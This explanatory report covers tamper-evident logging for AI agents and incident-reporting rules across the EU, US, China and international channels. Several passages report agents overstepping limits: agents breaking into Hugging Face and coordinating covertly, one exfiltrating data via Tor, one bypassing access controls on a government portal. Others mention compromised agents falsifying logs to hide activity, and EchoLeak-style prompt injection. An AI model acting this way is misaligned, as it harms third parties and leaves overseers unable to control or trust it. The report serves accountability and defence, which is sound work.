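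The revision removed sessions, which makes it harder for a server to group an agent's calls. Under the previous version, a server could issue a session ID that all later requests had to carry. Request numbers are a poor substitute because each needs to differ only from those of requests still awaiting a reply, so an agent could use the number 2 many times in a day. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, Model Context Protocol rules require the agent software to send the call again under a new number. One intended cancellation can then leave two entries in Singapore, and an investigator would need the supplier's log to tell a retry from a second decision by the model.

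Model Context Protocol now requires each web request to include its method and tool name in a header, outside the main message, and the server must reject the request if the header and message disagree. A company that routes calls through a gateway can therefore log every call to cancel_order without reading the main message. A tool's developer can also mark an argument, such as an order number, to be copied into a header, but the protocol advises against this for passwords and personal data.

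A common audit format does not seem close. In an earlier roadmap for 2026, Model Context Protocol maintainers listed audit trails among the problems businesses face and expected to address most of these problems through optional extensions. Later work mostly improved authorization, as Model Context Protocol acknowledged in August. The 16 November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets five priorities for the following six to twelve months and mentions neither audit trails nor tracing. One priority is agent identity and delegation, which could make the principal and token fields more trustworthy. The maintainers plan the next release for 30 March 2027 and may still add work that the roadmap omits.

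### Detecting changes with hash chains and checkpoints

Suppose an administrator at the supplier changes the approval field from "none requested" to "approved". An ordinary log gives no sign of this. In a hash chain, the software stores with each entry *eᵢ* a hash that also covers the hash before it:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ∥ *eᵢ*)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value. So each hash depends on every earlier entry. If the cancellation is entry 500 of 1,000, changing one letter of it changes *h₅₀₀* and every hash after it. A reader who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 500.

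The administrator can respond by recalculating the last 501 hashes, which takes a computer well under a second and makes the altered chain consistent again. To catch this, somebody outside the administrator's control must already hold one of the original hashes.

A signed checkpoint serves this purpose. At 22:00 the supplier signs a short statement containing the number of entries, the latest hash and the time, and sends it to the hospital and an auditor. If the administrator changes the 21:04 entry the next morning and rebuilds the chain, it no longer matches the checkpoint. The administrator could have changed the entry unnoticed only before 22:00, so more frequent checkpoints leave less time for tampering. The number of entries helps reveal whether someone has cut off the end of the chain, since the shorter chain is still valid. The hospital and the auditor can also compare checkpoints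 to tell whether the supplier has shown them different logs.

Recipients learn almost nothing about the supplier's business from a checkpoint, because a hash does not reveal the entries it was computed from. Companies can therefore share checkpoints much more easily than the logs themselves.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

A chain is awkward when a company wants to disclose a single entry. If the Singapore operator's log contains a million entries and the cancellation is near the beginning, a reader must work through nearly the whole log, including other customers' orders, to check the cancellation against the latest hash.

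A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the software calculates *a* = H(*e₁*), *b* = H(*e₂*), *c* = H(*e₃*) and *d* = H(*e₄*). It then hashes these in pairs to get H(*a* ∥ *b*) and H(*c* ∥ *d*), and hashes those two together to get a single hash, the root. To prove that *e₃* is in the log, the operator supplies *e₃*, *d* and H(*a* ∥ *b*). The reader calculates *c*, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a* ∥ *b*), and compares the outcome with the root in a signed checkpoint.

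Each level halves the number of hashes, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* of them. Because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, twenty hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, are enough to prove that one entry is among a million. The operator could prove that it received the cancellation at 21:04 without showing anyone else's orders. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's in the same order, so nobody has removed or rewritten an older entry.

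Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps browsers detect wrongly issued web certificates, has used Merkle trees in this way for more than a decade. The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) has designed a more general service that adds a signed statement to such a log and returns a receipt. A company could submit the checkpoints of its agent logs to a service like this, although the group designed it mainly for software supply chains.

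### What tamper evidence misses

Neither a chain nor a tree can reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the supplier's agent software skips the entry for a cancellation, the next entry links to the last one recorded, and every check succeeds.

A second company's log can expose such a gap. The supplier and the Singapore operator both see the call, so if only one log has it, an investigator knows where to look. The evidence would be stronger if the server signed each reply together with a hash of the request, because the supplier would then hold proof of what the server had accepted. The core MCP specification defines no such receipt, so the two companies would have to add it. Even signed receipts fail if both companies have a reason to hide the event and agree on what to delete.

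An operator that holds every copy of its hashes, including the checkpoints, can rewrite the whole log. Many companies could truthfully say they use a hash chain and still be able to do this. A customer who wants to rely on the log should therefore ask who else receives the checkpoints, and how often.

Writing a false entry is easier than altering an entry later. If the purchasing agent writes its own log, it can record that it checked each order when it did not, and the chain will preserve the false entry. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate logs to hide its activity, and that an attacker who knows what companies record can design an attack that the logs will not capture. The software that transmits the tool call should write the entry and immediately send it to a machine the agent cannot reach.

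Agents may also act outside the channels that a company watches. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goli recounts how they exploited flaws in Artifactory, an internal service for storing software packages, to communicate with one another and reach the internet. Log entries for approved tool calls would not fully record such an event, however well a company protected them. Investigators would also need records from the network and the internal services involved.

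### What recent incidents reveal about reconstruction

Investigators recovered a great deal of information in the Hugging Face case. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 later joined the attack. OpenAI ran all these agents, which made the investigation easier than it would be for a task spread over three companies.

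It took longer to connect what had happened at the two organisations. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July. An agent that breaks into a system is unlikely to supply a useful trace ID, so the victim may have little to search for beyond times and network addresses.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, was quicker when an agent in one of its own tests tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Its monitoring detected unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

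In a third case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. The agency concerned, Services Australia, was not notified until 10 September, 84 days later. By then, a company that deleted its traces after 30 days would have had nothing to match with the agency's records.

These cases are too few and too different to show how often reconstruction succeeds, but they suggest that success depends on live monitoring and on how long each side keeps its records, as well as on the format of the entries.

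### How much to record

Saving an agent's whole context at every step soon takes a lot of storage, because the context grows as the agent works. Suppose a task has 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Saving the whole context each time would store 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 40.2 million tokens, or about 160 megabytes of text, compared with 400,000 tokens, or 1.6 megabytes, for saving only what each step adds. An investigator can rebuild the context from the smaller record if the agent software also logs each time it shortens or summarises earlier text. The log can store tool definitions in the same way, with one full copy and a hash in each later entry.

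Full recording is harder to reconcile with confidentiality than with limited storage. The supplier's complete log would reveal its prices, shortages and customers, and OpenTelemetry warns that model messages are likely to contain personal data. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an attacker could cause an incident at a competitor so that the resulting report discloses confidential information. They therefore separate the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses, though they consider how to divide the two an open research question.

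A supplier can delete personal data without breaking a tamper-evident log. It keeps the text of each entry in ordinary storage and adds to the chain only a hash of the text combined with a random value. If it has to erase an employee's details, it deletes the text and the random value. The remaining hash reveals nothing useful, and the rest of the chain still passes every check.

Goli proposes matching the amount of logging to the risk, so that an agent that summarises public documents needs less than one that moves money or changes records. This is sensible, but the supplier could easily make the mistake of setting the level separately for each agent. The duplicate checker can only read orders, so it would get the least detailed log, even though its list determined which orders the purchasing agent cancelled. The supplier would do better to set one level for the whole task, based on the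 most harmful action that any agent in it can take.

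## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

The German supplier might have no duty to report the cancelled orders to any authority, even if it kept a complete, tamper-evident log of them. Reporting duties depend on the kind of AI system or model a company supplies and how much harm has occurred.

Five sets of rules matter most for agents. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can follow Commitment 9 to meet a binding duty that applies to the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of such models. China's measures on cybersecurity incidents cover almost anyone who runs a network there.

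| Rules | What triggers a report | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Near-misses | Report public? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No, with one narrow exception | No | August 2026 on paper; in practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
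| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, if a model with systemic risk is involved | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Companies track them but need not report them | No | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen model or loss of control; a catastrophe; some deception by a model | Frontier developer, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Only the deception trigger | Anonymised yearly summary | January 2026 |
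| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | As in California | No | January 2027 |
| China, incident reporting measures | A network incident of at least the "relatively major" grade | Network operator, to the provincial cyberspace authority; for critical infrastructure, to the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No | No | November 2025 |

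In all five, the report goes to a public authority and not to the person or company harmed.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results. The European Commission (2025) repeats them in its draft guidance on Article 73:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
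- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for agents. If an agent cancels an order and a doctor postpones treatment as a result, the patient's injury from the delay can still count.

The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text, sets two time limits. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any event within 15 days of when it, or where applicable the deployer, became aware of the incident. The 15-day limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The latter is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that has harmed, or is likely to harm, their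 collective interests in several member states. The inclusion of likely harm is the closest Article 73 comes to covering an event before anyone is hurt.

A provider that lacks the full facts may send an incomplete report and add to it later. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider immediately and then the authority. The provider must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. That rule protects less evidence when the agent runs on another company's model, because Article 73 does not stop that company from replacing the model.

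Under the amended Act, reports go to the AI Office instead of a national authority when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain. Several AI companies do this with their own agents. If two similar agents harmed a hospital, a German authority might therefore handle one case and the AI Office in Brussels the other.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments postponing the requirements for high-risk systems took effect on 27 July. Since Article 73 covers only those systems, it probably has little to apply to until December 2027. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected the final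 guidance to apply from August 2026, but the Commission had apparently not issued it by early December 2026.

Even when the duty applies in full, other laws will cover part of it. A bank already reports major computer failures under EU financial rules, so it would report an AI incident under Article 73 only if the incident involved fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example.

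Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists early warning for authorities among the purposes of the reporting duty. A report made after harm has occurred can warn other users of the same system, but it can't prevent the harm to the first victim.

### General-purpose models and Commitment 9

The Commission's draft guidance leaves out general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, because a different article covers them. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay", relevant information about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty also applies to foreign providers that place a model on the EU market (Article 2 of the amended text in Osborne Clarke's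 *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Commitment 9 turns "without undue delay" into fixed periods, which start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model itself
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

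The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. In November 2025 the Commission published a template whose fields match the commitment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

The AI Act does not mention near-misses, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The Code requires a company to notify the AI Office of serious incidents, but not of each near-miss. The company must still consider near-misses when it identifies risks, and they can oblige it to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. An official may therefore learn of a near-miss only when it has led the company to revise a document.

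The first known filings show how uncertain the reporting threshold is. OpenAI reported to the Commission that its agents had taken over a little-used German wiki. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, and Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition. The Commission confirmed the filing in September 2026 but did not disclose when it was made or under which provision, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met a deadline. The Code may have made the decision to report easier, because signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny at the time, and a less prominent provider with the same doubts might well not have reported.

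Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, based on the July attack on Hugging Face. They argue that OpenAI was required to report the attack, but that reporting may not be required for comparable incidents in future.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. The question about numbers suggests that the reports the Commission had received did not give a full count. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, and to follow up its questions with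 evaluations, fines or removal from the market where necessary.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
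- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, causing death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The threshold is far higher than in the EU, where serious harm to one patient can be enough. If an agent broke into another company's computers and injured nobody, the incident would be reportable only if it fit the last item on the list or caused more than a billion dollars of damage.

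SB 53 is unusual among these laws because that last item requires a report when a model has deceived its developer, even if nobody was harmed. The law still excludes many near-misses, such as an agent that openly ignores an instruction and fails.

California exempts individual incident reports from public-records disclosure. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year. The office must also accept reports from members of the public. A hospital could therefore submit one, but it would have to suspect that a frontier model was involved and would rarely have evidence of that.

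New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's SB 53. Under the New York law, a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. California's general deadline may fall more than a week later.

### China's network rules

The measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, cover all kinds of network incidents. An incident is an event that harms a network, an information system or the data and applications on it, and damages the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a software defect, human error or a natural disaster. Operators grade incidents on a four-step scale and must report the upper three grades. An incident reaches the lowest of these three, "relatively major", if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes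 a direct loss of more than five million yuan (about 700,000 US dollars).

The operator has four hours to send a first notice, which can be brief and leave the cause for later. That is very little time to find out what an agent did, but the operator only needs to know that its systems or data have been damaged. Once it has dealt with the incident, it has 30 days to send a full analysis.

These measures fit cases where an agent deletes a company's database. They fit much less well when an agent makes a harmful decision, such as rejecting patients' claims for treatment. Because the network still works perfectly, the operator may see no incident to grade.

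### The US federal practices of October 2026

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 73, but NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) offers voluntary advice written specifically for agents. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too.

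The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit. An incident can occur in development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised contact with outsiders, so an incident need not involve hacking. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

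This definition can apply much earlier than Article 73. If the purchasing agent skipped a required approval and cancelled a batch of orders, the supplier could treat that as a control incident that evening, before any hospital ran short. If the approval software blocked the attempt at the last moment, the attempt might be a near-miss.

When the NSA (2026) announced the practices on 20 October, it described these incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impact outside the user's intent. That description could include an agent's honest mistake. The document itself covers only incidents in which the agent compromised a limit, and companies should follow its wording.

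#### Why prompt injection does not count

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. When an agent obeys hostile text hidden in a web page, the agencies consider its actions instructed by the attacker and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor.

The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its data is the target. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's server on its own initiative. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, draws a similar line. It lists prompt injection among attacks on AI, and places false answers and operational failures in a second category of harm from misuse or malfunction.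 NIST planned separate work on each category.

The distinction makes sense for engineers, because better protection against hostile text will not fix an agent that exceeds its task unprompted. It is much less useful in the first hours of an incident, because a company can usually see which orders are gone before it knows why, and may need days to find a hidden instruction in the agent's context. It would be safer to follow the reporting steps for both categories at first and drop one when the cause is clear.

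#### Telling affected parties, government and the public

The last three practices advise companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Coordination with affected parties would matter most to the hospital, which could look for another source of medicine if it heard in time, but none of the five sets of rules in the table has an equivalent. An earlier practice advises companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. The hospital could use that channel only if it knew that an agent was involved and whose agent it was.

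Large companies have begun to notify affected parties on their own initiative. By the start of October, before the agencies released their practices, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is persuasive because the practices are voluntary and address the organisation that runs the agent (the operator). Victims depend on the operator to recognise the incident, trace who was affected and decide to tell them. But the operator usually holds the only evidence that an agent was responsible, so advice on notification has to start with the operator. Separate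 guidance for victims could explain which records to save and what to ask the operator for.

In November, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on a workshop held on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and other groups. The report examines both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the report, lists future tasks that include updating NIST's general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, creating resources for model developers, working on evidence and information sharing, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. A company in the medicine case would need to know those responsibilities before it could decide who should notify the hospital.

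### Why agents strain the definitions

Most of these rules assume an event with a date, a cause and a responsible company. But an agent can cause harm through many small steps, each of which it has permission to take. Suppose the purchasing agent wrongly cancels one order every evening for three weeks. No single cancellation is serious, and the hospital's stock falls too slowly for anyone to notice. Under Article 73 there is no serious incident until a patient suffers, and under the US definition each evening's action may be too small to count as significant. A company could add up an agent's errors over a task or a month and judge the total.

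Pustozerova and colleagues describe an agent incident as a trajectory, a sequence of reasoning, tool calls and memory use that ends in a harmful state. They do not specify how far back a company has to look. An attacker might plant a false entry in an agent's memory that has no effect until the following year, and by then the company may have deleted its records of the beginning of the trajectory.

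A failure may also arise from the way two companies' programs interact. For example, the duplicate checker might return a list of possible duplicates, which the purchasing agent then treats as confirmed. Each program has worked as its developer intended, so each developer can honestly conclude that its product did not malfunction. An authority would learn of the problem only if someone reported the interaction. Under Article 73, the provider of the high-risk system must report it, but that provider may know little about the other company's program.

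Reporting deadlines also depend on when the company is considered to have found out. The Code counts from awareness that the model was involved, California from discovery of the incident, and New York from the developer's determination that one occurred. Article 73 counts from awareness of the serious incident, which a provider could argue includes knowing that its system played a part. With agents, these moments can be weeks apart. A support employee may hear of a missing delivery on the first day, an engineer may find the agent's mistake on the tenth, and the company's lawyers may conclude on the twentieth that the incident was reportable. If the deadline runs from the lawyers' conclusion, the company has an incentive to investigate slowly.

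Article 73 also does not cover successful attacks that have not yet done serious harm because, as Pustozerova and colleagues note, the duty to report is triggered by harm rather than compromise. EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker's message extract data from Microsoft's office assistant, would therefore not have to be reported under Article 73 unless someone used it to cause one of the four kinds of harm. The US practices also exclude this attack, because an attacker gave the instruction. Neither requires an AI incident report when an agent has been hijacked but has not yet caused harm, although ordinary cybersecurity rules may require a report.

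### What a report on an agent could contain

Neither Article 73 nor its draft guidance focuses on tool calls and sub-agents, so Pustozerova and colleagues drew up their own list of contents. Two lead authors compared how the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, define AI systems and AI agents, and combined this comparison with contributions from their 23 experts. Each expert wrote on their own field and did not have to endorse the rest, so the list does not represent a consensus.

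The paper identifies three features of agents that affect reporting. Agents act over a sequence of steps, have more direct effects on other systems and often combine several models. These features are not unique to agents but are more pronounced in them. Most of the 17 elements in the proposed report come from the records that the experts want companies to keep, such as the model's reasoning and the tools it used. The report would add the agent's actions on the operating system, the limits of trust between components, and a description of how several agents worked together. That description would contain the planned arrangement of agents, the arrangement that ran, the protocols that coordinated them and all messages between them.

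In the medicine case, it would show that the purchasing agent used a duplicate checker and what the checker sent back. A report limited to one system's inputs and outputs could leave out the checker.

The list is very long for a first notice due within days. It also includes access tokens, and copying these in full into a report is as risky as copying them into a log. The experts focused on attacks against agents and only suggested that the same description could be used for accidents.

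One suggestion for getting companies to report honestly is to replace free text with categories broad enough that readers cannot identify a company from an unusual combination of categories. But categories that are too broad would hide the differences that make reports useful. Another suggestion is to set the amount of detail by purpose, with less in a public report than in evidence for a court.

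Their model is European aviation, where the law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment. The evidence from aviation is encouraging, but it comes from an industry with licensed pilots, a limited number of airlines and decades of shared practice. A small company that connects an agent to an ordering system may not know that a reporting scheme exists.

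### The cancelled orders, hour by hour

Suppose the German supplier built the purchasing agent itself, the hospital is also in Germany, and the US company's model has systemic risk. The hours below count from the cancellations at 21:04 on Monday, 9 November 2026.

- **Hour 0.** The agent cancels the orders and the Singapore server confirms. Nobody knows that anything is wrong, and no duty arises. If the agent skipped a required approval, this could already be a control incident under the US practices, which the supplier is free to ignore. If the supplier's rules allowed the cancellations, it is more likely an ordinary error.
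- **Hour 59, Thursday morning.** A hospital pharmacist notices that a delivery is missing and calls the supplier. No patient has suffered yet, and none of the five sets of rules requires a report. The hospital is neither provider nor deployer of the agent, so the AI Act gives it nothing to do.
- **Hour 65, Thursday afternoon.** The hospital postpones a treatment and a patient's condition becomes seriously worse. It tells the supplier at once. This is a kind of harm that Article 73 covers, but the ordering agent is almost certainly not a high-risk system, so the supplier has no duty to report it.
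- **Hour 85, Friday morning.** The supplier finds the cancellations in its log. If the agent were high-risk and the postponed rules already applied, the supplier would now have to report without waiting for proof, and by 27 November at the latest. If the patient had died on Thursday, the limit would be 22 November.
- **Hour 156, the following Monday.** The supplier sends the order list to the US model company, whose engineers conclude that the model misread it. The company now knows that its model was involved in serious harm to a person's health. It may have to report to the AI Office under Article 55, and under the Code it would have until 1 December, 22 days after the cancellations.

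The company furthest from the patient may therefore be the only one with a duty to report, and it learns of the harm only if the supplier chooses to tell it. That company could also argue that the supplier caused the injury by letting the agent cancel medicine orders without approval. The word "indirectly" in the legal definition weakens that argument, but no published decision has settled the question.

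California's law would probably add no reporting duty, because a misread list is hard to describe as loss of control and one patient's injury is far from a catastrophe. New York's law does not apply until January. China's measures would not apply either, because no network in China is involved.

None of the five sets of rules applies to the Singapore operator at any point, because its server received a valid request and carried it out. Unless its contract with the supplier requires it to share its records, the operator can wait until somebody asks for them.

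If a thief used the supplier's access token to cause the incident, it would be a cybersecurity incident with different reporting duties. If the supplier is covered by NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, it must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of discovery, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Its first deadline would be Saturday morning. NIS2 also lets companies report near-misses voluntarily. Even with the same orders, hospital and patient, an outside attack could bring in the German cybersecurity authority within a day, while the agent's own mistake might never be reported to a German authority.

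## How incident information reaches other countries

Incident information mostly crosses borders through voluntary channels, direct contacts between organisations, and the news. If a thief cancelled the hospital's orders with a stolen token, the German cybersecurity authority might hear about it within a day. Nobody in Germany would have to tell Singapore's authority, although it would want to know because a server there had accepted the requests and the thief might try the same attack on the server's other customers.

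### Where the legal path ends

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident, so the Commission also learns of an incident reported in Germany involving a high-risk system. Article 78 allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have confidentiality arrangements.

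California's SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not list foreign authorities as recipients. China's measures deal only with reports to Chinese authorities.

Before a German report on the cancelled orders could be of use in Singapore, several things would have to happen:

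1. The supplier recognises the incident and reports it, probably voluntarily.
2. The German authority notices that a foreign server was involved, which the report may not mention.
3. It finds the right counterpart, which could be Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, its media and technology regulator or its health ministry.
4. It checks whether it may send the personal data and trade secrets in the report abroad.
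5. The Singapore authority asks the operator for its log, possibly without any power to demand it.

Reporting laws mostly address the first of these steps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Cross-border exchange of information was among the clearest gaps. The assessment drew on public information, so it would have missed confidential arrangements between governments.

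| Channel | What it carries | Who receives it | Must anyone share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework and incident monitor | Descriptions of incidents and hazards | Anyone | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Member companies | Not by law |
| Network of AI institutes | Evaluation methods and results | Participating governments | No |
| Cyber emergency teams | Signs of attacks, flaws in software | Other teams, and sometimes the public | Within the EU, if an incident affects another member state |
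| Paris Call | Alerts on serious incidents, once somebody sets up a system | Governments and companies | No |

### A common form from the OECD

Authorities can compare incidents more easily if they ask the same questions about each one. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 such questions, or criteria, for the OECD. They started from four existing systems: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor, and the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public collection of harms and near-harms.

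These four systems yielded 88 possible criteria. Ten appeared in at least three of the four, and the OECD kept them all. It then added 19 that it considered essential for understanding an incident, such as who is submitting the report and whether several AI systems interacted. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory. A report from the hospital in the medicine case might answer them like this:

| Mandatory item | Possible answer |
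|---|---|
| Title | Purchasing agent cancels hospital medicine orders |
| Description | A delivery did not arrive, and a patient's treatment started late |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Hospital pharmacist, as an affected party |
| Supporting material | Delivery records and the supplier's explanation |
| Severity | Serious incident |
| Type of harm | Physical |

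The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the company behind it are optional. The hospital could therefore fill in every mandatory item without giving a foreign authority any reason to think the incident concerns that authority's country. Optional items also cover the system's level of autonomy and any interaction between AI systems, but no item is specifically for recording which tool server an agent called. The OECD expects some authorities to make more items mandatory. An authority that wants to share reports abroad should start with the country and the companies involved.

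Unlike Article 73, the framework covers hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) as well as incidents that have caused harm. A blocked attempt to cancel the orders could qualify as a hazard.

No country has to use the framework. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it but name none that had adopted it. They designed it to complement national reporting rules, so an authority could keep its own form and convert the answers to the framework's format when it wants to share them.

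The AI Incidents Monitor publicly lists incidents from many countries. In 2025 it drew them from news outlets selected partly by web traffic, and the OECD planned to let people submit reports directly. The monitor is useful for spotting trends but poor at early warning, because the cancelled orders would appear only after a journalist had written about them. A confidential report to a German authority would not appear at all. The OECD's recall portal instead holds product recalls that government authorities in 47 jurisdictions have issued or announced.

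### What AI companies tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for the safety of advanced AI. The forum presented its work at a May 2026 workshop in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It runs a channel for three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards
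- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking skills

The forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions, whereas a mandatory report goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event. An incident in which an agent exceeds its task does not fit neatly into the three categories, though the company could describe the capability that made it possible.

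The forum warns governments against information-sharing rules that trigger reporting duties by accident. This concern is reasonable, because if a company's message to a competitor counted as proof that it knew of a reportable incident, the message could start a legal deadline, and the company's lawyers might advise against sending it. The forum also objects to deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, but this objection is weaker where the law accepts an incomplete first notice, as Article 73 does.

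Through this channel, one developer can warn another within hours, even across borders, because the companies do not need a government's help. But it would do little for the German supplier or the Singapore operator, which do not develop advanced models and would depend on a member company to pass on relevant information.

### AI institutes and cyber emergency teams

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI. In November 2024, ten founding members, including the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, formed a network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members work mainly on how to test models and compare results, and they have run joint tests of agents. Membership does not oblige an institute to tell the others about an incident.

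The network could still be useful after an incident, because its members know one another and can understand a technical account. For example, Singapore's institute could ask its US counterpart whether a model had misread order lists in tests. The US centre could answer only if it had run such tests and its agreement with the model company allowed it to share the results.

Cyber emergency teams have much more practice at exchanging urgent information. Most countries have a national team that collects reports of attacks, helps victims and warns others. Many teams belong to FIRST, a worldwide association, and label messages with its Traffic Light Protocol, so a team that receives a warning from abroad knows immediately whom it may tell. Recipients may not pass on a message labelled red. They may share an amber message with people in their organisation or its clients who need to know, and a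 green one with the wider security community. Anyone may read a message labelled "clear".

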